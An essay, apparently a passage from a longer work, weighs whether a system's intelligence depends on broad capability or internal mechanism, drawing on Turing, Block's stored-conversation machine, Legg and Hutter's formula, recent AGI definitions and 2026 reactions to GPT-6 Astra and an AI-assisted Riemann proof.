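# What settles whether a system is intelligent, general capability or internal mechanism

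## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked whether a machine can be intelligent. The question has two parts: what intelligence is, and how anyone could tell that a machine had it. For a long time the machines were mostly imaginary, but programs now hold conversations, operate ordinary office software and help with research mathematics. People who agree about what such a program can do may still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

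They did so in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra is a language model, a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with a human breadth of ability, though definitions differ. Brockman pointed to what the model could do, above all its ability to use a computer. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that it matched *all* human cognitive abilities and expected it to fail at things an eight-year-old can do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6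 Astra*, called the system impressive, but wanted to know how robust its abilities were and regretted that outsiders knew so little about how it worked. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games, had just given Astra a very high score but still declined to call it AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that nobody has a definition stable enough to judge by.

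None of these people disputed the test results, and a higher score would not have settled the matter, because each was asking about something different. Walsh asked about breadth, Marcus about robustness and inner workings, ARC Prize about learning, and Johnson about whether the question was fit to be answered at all.

### Two senses of "intelligent"

Part of the difficulty is that people use "intelligent" in two senses. They often use it to compare, as when they say one sister is more intelligent than the other, meaning quicker or cleverer. They also use it to distinguish things that think from things that do not, and in that sense both sisters are intelligent and a kettle is not. The philosopher Ned Block notes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that debates about machines use the word in this second sense, to mean something like having thought or reason. People who ask whether a machine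 is "really" intelligent nearly always mean it this way.

Discussions of AGI shift between comparing a system's ability with that of humans and saying that it thinks. OpenAI has at times described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which is a comparison. A machine can outperform humans without anyone crediting it with thought, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, uses the calculator to separate level of ability from breadth. Calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate yet general. Similarly, a small child can attempt a great many things but does most of them badly, and nobody doubts that she thinks.

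### What intelligence is, and what is evidence for it

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) tried to avoid relying on the word "think". If its meaning lay in common usage, he wrote, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which is absurd. He replaced the question with one about an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He recognized that a machine might do something that should be called thinking and still fail, because its thinking was unlike ours. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well.

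Readers have treated the game either as a test of whether a machine is intelligent, which like other tests may sometimes give the wrong result, or as a definition, so that being intelligent simply means passing. Block objects that the definition makes a measuring instrument infallible. It would be absurd to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed had done so for some irrelevant reason. Similarly, if a doctor defined fever as a high reading on one particular thermometer, that thermometer could never be wrong, even if it was broken.

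Doctors routinely keep the two questions apart. Malaria is an infection with a parasite. A fever that returns every other day is evidence of malaria, and a doctor without a microscope may treat the patient on that evidence and usually be right. If repeated blood tests then find no parasite, the doctor withdraws the diagnosis, even though the fever has not changed. The doctor defines the disease by something internal, the infection, but can still reasonably rely on an outward sign as evidence of it.

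Block takes the same attitude to intelligence. He holds that the process inside a system decides whether its behaviour is intelligent, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He grants that we normally judge a system's intelligence by what it can do, and adds only that such evidence can mislead. One of his examples is a real program, written by Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s, that played the part of a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out "father" and produced one of its stock replies about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But Block also says that the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do, so seeing more of its behaviour corrected the mistake.

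Conversely, a person may hold that intelligence is just wide ability and still want to look inside a system, because no set of tests covers every task and knowing how the system works helps predict how it will do on the rest. Marcus gives a reason of this kind when he writes that he is less confident about what Astra can and cannot do without a clearer idea of how it works inside. His point is about evidence and does not commit him to any view of what intelligence is.

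We can't assess a claim such as "it only predicts the next word, so it isn't intelligent" until we know what the speaker means by it. The speaker may mean that no system that works this way could count as intelligent, whatever it did. Or the speaker may expect such a system to fail on harder tasks, which we can test by giving it those tasks.

### Three criteria

Most of the argument turns on three properties, each of which has an everyday counterpart.

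*Generality* is breadth of ability. A good caretaker can mend a tap, calm a quarrel between tenants, read a fire plan and work out why the post keeps getting lost. A specialist may do each of these things better, but people are impressed that one person can do them all.

*Mechanism* is the internal process that turns a system's inputs into its outputs. For example, two pupils might hand in the same correct page of long division, though one worked it out and the other copied it from a neighbour. The teacher gives credit only to the pupil who worked it out, because of a difference in mechanism that can't be seen on the page.

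*Robustness* is the ability to keep performing well when a task is new or has changed in ways that should not matter. A learner who has memorised the driving test route may drive it perfectly but fail at the first diversion, while a competent driver can manage a hire car in a strange town in the rain.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A chess program may play strongly from any legal position but be unable to do anything else, which makes it robust but narrow. Another system might attempt almost any task but fail whenever the wording of the request changes. Behaviour reveals generality and robustness, at least in principle, but often does not reveal mechanism. Robustness is also hard to classify, because some people regard it as part of intelligence, while others value it as a sign of the right mechanism. For the second group, the failure at the diversion matters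 because it shows that the learner had memorised the route.

### What "mechanism" can mean

"How does it work?" has more than one correct answer. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels of explanation for anything that processes information and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the task, meaning what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions together define addition.

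The middle level covers the procedure and how the device represents what it works on. A cash register might store prices as decimal numbers, add the rightmost digits and carry, as children learn to do. It might instead store them in binary and follow different steps. The choice of representation can make an easy job hard, as anyone who has tried to multiply in Roman numerals knows.

The physical parts are the lowest level. Gears, transistors or a child with a pencil can all carry out the decimal procedure. Two engineers once used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that played noughts and crosses by the standard procedure that never loses.

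The dispute about machine intelligence is mostly about the middle level, the procedure. The two pupils don't differ at the top level, since both pages give the right quotient for every sum. On the physical parts, many people on both sides would agree with Turing, who warned against making much of the fact that computers and nervous systems are both electrical. Charles Babbage designed an entirely mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, and Turing considered it equivalent in principle to the electronic ones. Some philosophers, though, do think that living tissue matters. Block locates in the procedure the difference between a thinking person and Block's best-known invention, an imaginary machine that converses by looking up replies people wrote for it in advance.

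### Why nobody wrote down a language model's procedure

One can learn how a cash register works by asking its manufacturer, but this does not work for a language model because of how engineers make one. They begin with a neural network, in effect a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out more or less random. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program then checks what did come next and calculates an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The error is about 1.39 if that probability was one in four, and about 0.69 if it was one in two. The program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, then moves all of them slightly. It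 repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Later stages adjust the same weights again, for instance by reinforcement learning, which makes answers and actions more likely if they score well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pre-training (the text-prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend).

People write the training program and choose the text and the scoring, but nobody writes instructions for explaining the tides or finding the fault in a program. The procedure for answering is whatever the adjusted weights happen to carry out. Turing allowed for something like this in 1950, when he wanted his game to be open to working machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked because they had built them largely by experiment.

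In Marr's terms, the engineers know the task and the hardware but not the procedure that connects them. They chose the task that the training rewards, and they can read every weight and every multiplication on the chip. But a list of billions of numbers doesn't explain the procedure, just as a list of a brain's connections wouldn't. The training task doesn't reveal it either. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. That may be so, but it leaves open what form the knowledge takes. A network could lower its error by storing a great many phrases, by learning general rules, or by some mixture that varies by subject. To find out which, researchers have to examine the network or devise tests on which these possibilities would give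 different results.

### Four positions

People who know all of this still disagree. Some hold that a system with wide and flexible ability, able to do nearly everything a thinking being can do, is intelligent however it works. Others, including Block, hold that intelligence depends on the procedure that produces the behavior, so two systems could behave identically while only one of them was intelligent. A third group judges a system by how efficiently it learns new skills rather than by the skills it already has, which is the idea behind ARC Prize's definition of AGI. The rest think that "is it intelligent?" has no single answer worth pursuing, and would replace it with narrower questions about what a particular system can do, under what conditions and by what means.

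## The case that general capability is enough

Two computer scientists gave the most exact version of the view that general capability is enough. They wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to humans, flies, robots and chatbots.

### A formula for breadth

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) used the common features of experts' definitions of human intelligence to define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

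In their scheme, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns observations and rewards in response. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed each round, and the player guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The agent isn't told its goal and has to learn which actions bring rewards, as a dog does in training. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but a good player would keep count and change the guess if the coins turned out to be biased. Almost any game, test or practical problem fits this pattern.

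Their measure of intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

Here π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its "universal intelligence". An environment is μ (mu), and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

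Some weighting is unavoidable, since there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong.

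Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of one, two and three bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In the simplest, pressing the left button always earns the reward. In the second, the agent has to alternate between left and right, and in the third it has to enter a long sequence without a mistake. A specialist that always presses left scores 1, 0 and 0. A generalist works out each game by trial and error, loses some reward as it learns, and scores 0.7 in all three.

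Specialist: (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) + (1/8 × 0) = 0.5

Generalist: (1/2 × 0.7) + (1/4 × 0.7) + (1/8 × 0.7) = 0.6125

The generalist scores only slightly higher, because the specialist has mastered the environment that carries more than half the total weight. A specialist in the most complex environment would have scored 0.125. Legg and Hutter treat Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as this second kind of specialist. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it adds little to the total, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked. They also note that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

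The weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, so changing the language can change a ranking. For example, a weaker generalist that scored 0.5 in all three environments would get 0.4375 and lose to the button-pressing specialist. In a language that made the first environment the most complex and the last the simplest, the weaker generalist would still get 0.4375, but the specialist would drop to 0.125. Legg and Hutter admit that this can happen and that nobody has found an elegant way to choose the language, though they expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents.

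The philosopher Kenny Easwaran objects, in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that their ideal agent does best only on average over problems drawn from one particular probability distribution, and that this matters only if that distribution is somehow the correct one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. These objections count more against the ranking than against the view that broad ability is all there is to intelligence. Someone can hold that view and still accept that, when two agents are good at different things, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent.

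Another difficulty is that nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter answer by distinguishing a definition from a test, and compare the case of randomness. A truly random sequence has no regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so people run a set of statistical tests and accept that a sequence that passes may still contain a pattern. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could build a sequence that followed a rule and passed them all. Block's complaint about treating Turing's game as a definition is very similar. For practical use, Legg and Hutter suggest trying an agent on a large sample of simulated environments, with a computable measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence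 Measure*.

### Why the formula ignores the inside

The formula measures how well an agent performs across environments, regardless of how the agent works. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional", and they accept that an absurdly large table of stored answers would be highly intelligent if it did well enough in enough environments. The philosopher John Searle argued that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that their measure already counts understanding if it affects what an agent achieves in any environment, and that otherwise they see no practical reason to care about it.

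General capability is a good test for people who want to build powerful and flexible machines, which Legg and Hutter say is their aim. They do not deny that consciousness and other inner qualities exist, only that these are relevant to that aim. This leaves open whether a machine thinks at all. Their formula cannot settle that question by itself, because it assigns a number to every agent, including one that presses buttons at random, and does not specify how high a score must be to count as thinking.

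### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature*, that current language models are generally intelligent, meaning that they can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. As Erika Johnson explains in the University of California's account of the essay, they ask for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for more than superficial performance within them. They do not ask for perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either, or for a system that works like a human brain.

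Chen and colleagues mainly argue that fairness requires judging machines the way we judge people. We decide whether other people understand from what they do, without looking inside their heads. When a new colleague gives sensible directions, spots the flaw in a plan and gets the joke, we conclude that she is thinking, because that explains what she does better than luck would. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain all the available evidence. No single exchange is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues note that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for language models.

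Chen and colleagues sort that evidence into three tiers. A system at "Turing-test level" can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. An expert-level system wins gold medals in olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and handles creative and practical questions. A superhuman system makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think that the best models had reached expert level at the time of writing, and that it would be unfair to demand such discoveries, since hardly any human makes them.

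Several of the objections that Chen and colleagues consider are really about mechanism. Critics say that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, such as whether a bottle would have broken had it fallen on carpet. They are defining a world model by what a system can do, so their reply will satisfy only people who already accept that approach. To the complaint that models "hallucinate", or state falsehoods confidently, they answer that humans have false memories and biases. Elisa Freschi, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, thinks this misses the point, because the models' mistakes can be of a completely different kind from ours. Critics also say that children learn from far fewer examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took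 ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. Legg and Hutter had made a similar point about brains: if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, attacks the appeal to fairness itself. He points out that when we judge other people, we know not only how they behave but also that they are human and have ordinary human brains, and an inference to the best explanation has to take account of everything we know. In his analogy, a shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if she learned that people had spent years making lifelike imitations and that the shop might stock them. Similarly, engineers have trained language models on text that thinking people wrote, so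 text that reads like the work of a thinking person is weaker evidence of thought when it comes from a model.

Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be stronger evidence of intelligence in one case than in another, which explains why we need so little evidence before crediting other people with thought. How much this weakens Chen and colleagues' argument depends on what kind of property intelligence is. An imitation apple that tasted right and fed people as well as a real one would be just as nourishing, but eating it would not show that it had grown on a tree. If intelligence is like being nourishing, the machine's record is enough to show that it is intelligent. Maudlin thinks intelligence is more like having grown on a tree, because we get our idea of it from what we ourselves do and attribute it to others when we believe they are doing something similar.

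### A Turing test, five minutes at a time

The conversational evidence includes a proper run of Turing's game. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not Chen's co-author Leon Bergen.) In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages for up to five minutes with a hidden human and a hidden machine at once, both trying to pass as human, and then had to say which was the person. A machine that nobody could tell from a human would be picked as the person half the time.

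Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of the games it played, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56%. Jones and Bergen also entered ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were not just guessing, and it won 23%. Both language models had instructions to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who typed short messages, used some slang and did not know much about the world. When told only to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%.

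Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, because in every game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. Even so, they conclude that the test directly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the more reliable signs of a human partner was ignorance of something that any AI should know. GPT-4.5 therefore did best when it hid how much it could do, which makes its success odd evidence for breadth. Chen and colleagues have to rest their argument mainly on what models do at expert level.

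### A score out of a hundred

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure breadth more systematically. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many different tests and analysing how the results were related. The list has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

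GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning and 4 out of 10 for vision. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, because they could not carry what they learned from one conversation to the next. In August 2026 the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' project still listed only these two scores, with none for Astra or its immediate predecessors.

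The total score doesn't show where a system is strong or weak. A system that was perfect in nine domains but could never form a new memory would score 90%, the same as one that fell slightly short in all ten. The tests may also measure something different when a machine takes them. Remembering a string of digits, for example, is hard for people but trivial for a computer. Psychologists have checked what a person's score on a test of memory or reasoning indicates about that person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that such checks cannot show whether the same test measures the same thing in a machine, or whether two machines with different tools and instructions have taken it under comparable conditions.

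Hendrycks and colleagues had a related concern. They preferred tests of specific abilities to broader tasks because a system might complete a broad task by using a workaround for an ability it lacked. This concern is about how the system gets its results, even though their score depends only on the results.

### The evidence of late 2026

Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026 without saying which of these standards he meant. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, went further and announced that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived,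 But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that none of the tests researchers had proposed over the years is generally accepted, then compared Astra with them. Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks at a computer's command line. It had also done very well on ARC Prize's puzzle games. These results showed great ability in many kinds of computer work, but nobody had tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence. For Turing's game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

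The society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra wrote the proposed proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. This distinction matters for claims about general intelligence because a company whose systems can collectively do everything has not necessarily built a single system that can do everything.

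In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of an even more famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. The proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof the day after its release, although people can barely read it.

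Chen and colleagues discuss the objection that language models are "stochastic parrots" which recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on truly new problems. The proof bears on this objection because the training text contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, pointing out that for three decades people had named this problem in advance as a sign to watch for. A critic therefore can't easily say that AI solved a famous problem that happened to suit machines. A critic could still insist that Claude recombined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too, and the objection would no longer give a reason to expect language models to fail on new problems.

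Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed AGI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) says that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months, and that nobody would have needed him if AGI had arrived. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which the search began in a simpler mathematical setting and he then redirected it to another that might allow two ideas to combine. Late in the argument, Claude made a crucial suggestion.

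Marcus's standard for AGI is very high. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and a well-educated adult could not have done it with any amount of guidance. But he is right that what Alpöge and Claude achieved together is uncertain evidence of what Claude could do alone. Even an unaided proof would have shown extraordinary depth in only one subject, where a program can check every answer. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind it to extend to "anything you can definitely test". That would cover a great deal, but not tasks without a definite test, such as calming a quarrel between tenants.

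### Which tasks, and whose ability

The phrase "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" doesn't specify which tasks are cognitive. Chen and colleagues leave out bodily skills, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. Chen and colleagues say that requiring them would be human-centred bias, since we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and paralysis did not diminish Stephen Hawking's intelligence. At Daily Nous, Daniel Story finds this puzzling because their own definition takes human tasks as the standard. He says such an alien might be intelligent and still lack AGI as they define it. *Turing cycles* (2026) also notes that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

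Leaving out manual skill is reasonable if the question is about minds. It is harder to justify leaving out the planning and noticing that go with it, as when someone makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Leaving out the ability to choose what to do is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues grant that language models act only when someone sets them a task, and compare them to the oracle at Delphi, which only answered questions. Will Conner, also at Daily Nous, replies that a system may need to be able to form new goals in new situations before it can count as generally intelligent. Forming goals is certainly a mental activity, so the reason for leaving out manual skill doesn't apply to it.

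The phrase also leaves open which human the machine has to match, and published standards differ widely on this. Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that Google DeepMind's scheme compares a system with people skilled at each task. A system that beats half of them is a "competent" AGI, one that beats 90% is an "expert", and one that beats them all is superintelligent.

| Who sets the standard | What a system must match | Verdict |
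|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas, in Musser | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Met by the first large language models |
| Chen and colleagues | The general competence of an individual human | Met by early 2026 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult in each of ten domains | GPT-5 at 57% in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, in Todd | The median skilled person, on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Not met in the 2025 update |
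| Walsh, in Information Age | All human cognitive abilities | Not met by Astra |

People can move between these standards without noticing. Forrester accuses Marcus of doing so. Marcus was one of the many researchers who signed the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but he answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. It is just as easy to do the opposite, announcing AGI by a lenient standard and letting the audience imagine a strict one.

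Most of these standards are too strict for deciding whether a machine thinks at all. A small child would fail nearly all of them, and so would a person with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that can prevent people from forming new memories. David Duffy, another contributor at Daily Nous, compares language models to such patients and doubts that such deficits rule out general intelligence. A machine that falls short of a well-educated adult may therefore still be intelligent. Someone who thinks general capability is enough can accept this, because they need not think it is required.

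## The case that the mechanism decides

Ned Block denies that general capability is enough to make a system intelligent. In 1981 he set out to show that two systems could respond identically in every possible situation even though one was fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. If he is right, no list of achievements can by itself settle whether a machine is intelligent. Block first built the strongest behavioural definition of intelligence he could, then tried to refute it.

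### The strongest behavioural definition

Turing's game relies on a fallible human judge. A sharp judge might recognise an intelligent machine by its mechanical style and fail it, while a gullible one might pass a keyword program like Weizenbaum's. Block therefore removed the judge. He assumed for the sake of argument, though he doubted it, that someone could say what makes a reply "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence. He also required sensible replies to anything an interrogator might have typed, so that a system could not pass merely because nobody thought of the right question.

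The definition then had to answer the objections that had defeated behaviourism, the view that a mental state is just a tendency to behave in certain ways. On this view, wanting an ice cream is a tendency to take one when someone offers it. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach objected that a person who wants an ice cream will take it only if she believes it is ice cream and doesn't mind owing a favour. Her behaviour depends on her other mental states too, so it can't define each of them separately. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and actors who perfectly imitate pain they don't feel. Paralysed people can also be in pain without moving.

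Block accepts these objections for pain and desire, but thinks they are much weaker against a behavioural account of intelligence. A person can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something without intelligence could pretend perfectly, on every subject, to be intelligent. The objections show that an intelligent being may fail to act intelligently, because it is paralysed or prefers to seem stupid. Block handles such cases by defining intelligence as a capacity instead of a tendency, since someone pretending to be stupid could still answer sensibly. His final definition identifies intelligence, or at least the kind people show in conversation, with the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks.

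### The machine with stored conversations

Block then describes a machine that fits the definition. A large, clever and well-funded team starts with every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour. The number of sequences is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and typing takes time. The team keeps those in which every second sentence is a reasonable thing to say at that point. To make the replies convincing, the team answers as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha answering questions at a teletype.

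The machine itself does very little. Suppose the interrogator types "Do you play cards?" The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, perhaps "Only whist, dear." If the interrogator then asks who taught her, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

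The machine has a sensible reply stored for whatever the interrogator types, so it has the capacity that the definition asks for. Yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to the team. The capacity to respond is still the machine's own, and the machine responds without thinking. A two-way radio, by contrast, only relays answers from a person who hears the question and thinks up a reply. Nobody on Block's team hears the interrogator, and they may all have stopped work years earlier.

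Block argues that the same method would work for a whole robot. An intelligent creature could have eyes that send its brain pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of sequences of these pictures could occur in a given time, so a team could in principle list them all and store a suitable movement for each. The lists would be absurdly long, even for conversation alone, but Block only needs the machine to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence has to hold in imaginary cases too.

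One answer is to accept the consequence that the machine is intelligent, as Legg and Hutter do. That is hard to do when the question is whether a machine thinks or reasons, since this one only matches strings of letters to get from a remark to its reply.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more modest answer to Block, which was to add the condition that an intelligent system must produce its sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially. Block's machine fails this condition because every extra remark multiplies the number of conversations it has to store. Block replied that this concedes his point, because the new condition is about what happens inside the system. He also found the condition unclear. If a system need only delay exponential growth long enough to pass the test, some more compact version of his machine might qualify. If it must avoid that growth altogether,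 people might not qualify, since our brains may only delay it too.

Dennett's condition is a small concession to the view that internal processing matters. A defender of general capability could grant that a giant list does not think and still hold that anything with wide ability and a memory of realistic size does think. Such a defender would seldom need to look inside a real machine to decide whether it thinks.

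### Jones and the grandmasters

Block's critics can also object that he has invented a stricter use of the word "intelligent", since we ordinarily apply it to something because of how it responds. Block answers with a story that, according to one of the philosophers who suggested it, really happened. Jones plays two of the world's best chess players at the same time, taking black against the first and white against the second. He waits for the first grandmaster to move, makes that move against the second, waits for the second to reply, and plays that reply against the first. He can't beat them both, since a win on one board means a loss on the other. Anyone watching a single game would think him brilliant, but he is only relaying the grandmasters' moves, using a method he got from a comic book.

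When we learn what Jones is doing, we stop treating his games as evidence of his intelligence, and we don't feel that we have changed the word's meaning. In ordinary usage, a performance can mislead if it only echoes someone else's intelligence. But a defender of general capability can explain Jones without looking inside his head. Jones would quickly lose to a single grandmaster if he had no second board, so he never had the ability he seemed to have. The story shows that some good performances mislead. To support the stronger claim that even a complete record of performance could mislead, Block has to rely on the stored conversations.

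Another worry is that if the machine's wit belongs to its programmers, the same may be true of every machine people make. Block disagrees. When his machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. If engineers instead gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its answers would be its own, just as a woman's intelligence is her own even if she owes it mostly to her parents' efforts.

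This distinction matters for language models because nobody wrote their replies in advance. Being built by people, or trained on what people wrote, is not enough to show that they have no more intelligence than a toaster. A model that recited a remembered paragraph would be echoing its author, as Jones echoed the grandmasters, but a model that worked out an answer by a general method it had acquired in training would not be. The same model might do both, on different questions.

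Block adds in a note that his machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, not because it echoes the intelligence of the team that made it. The team's role only explains why such a simple machine looks clever. An identical machine produced by a cosmic accident, with no team behind it, would be just as stupid.

### Martians and the missing theory

On Block's view, a system can be intelligent even if it works differently from us, though people often reject the view because they think it implies otherwise. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists from the two planets then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. The difference is like one between two designs for a reasoning machine. One design draws inferences directly from English sentences. The other first translates them into an artificial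 language that makes their logic explicit, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent.

The philosopher Michael Dummett had used Martians to argue that inner workings are irrelevant except through their effects on behaviour. Block thinks this goes too far. Many kinds of process may produce intelligent behaviour, he says, but it doesn't follow that every kind does. He rules out one kind of process but does not require any particular other.

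Block says his machine lacks "richness" of information processing. He suggests that this richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits he wishes he could say more. He defends himself by arguing that we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better definition.

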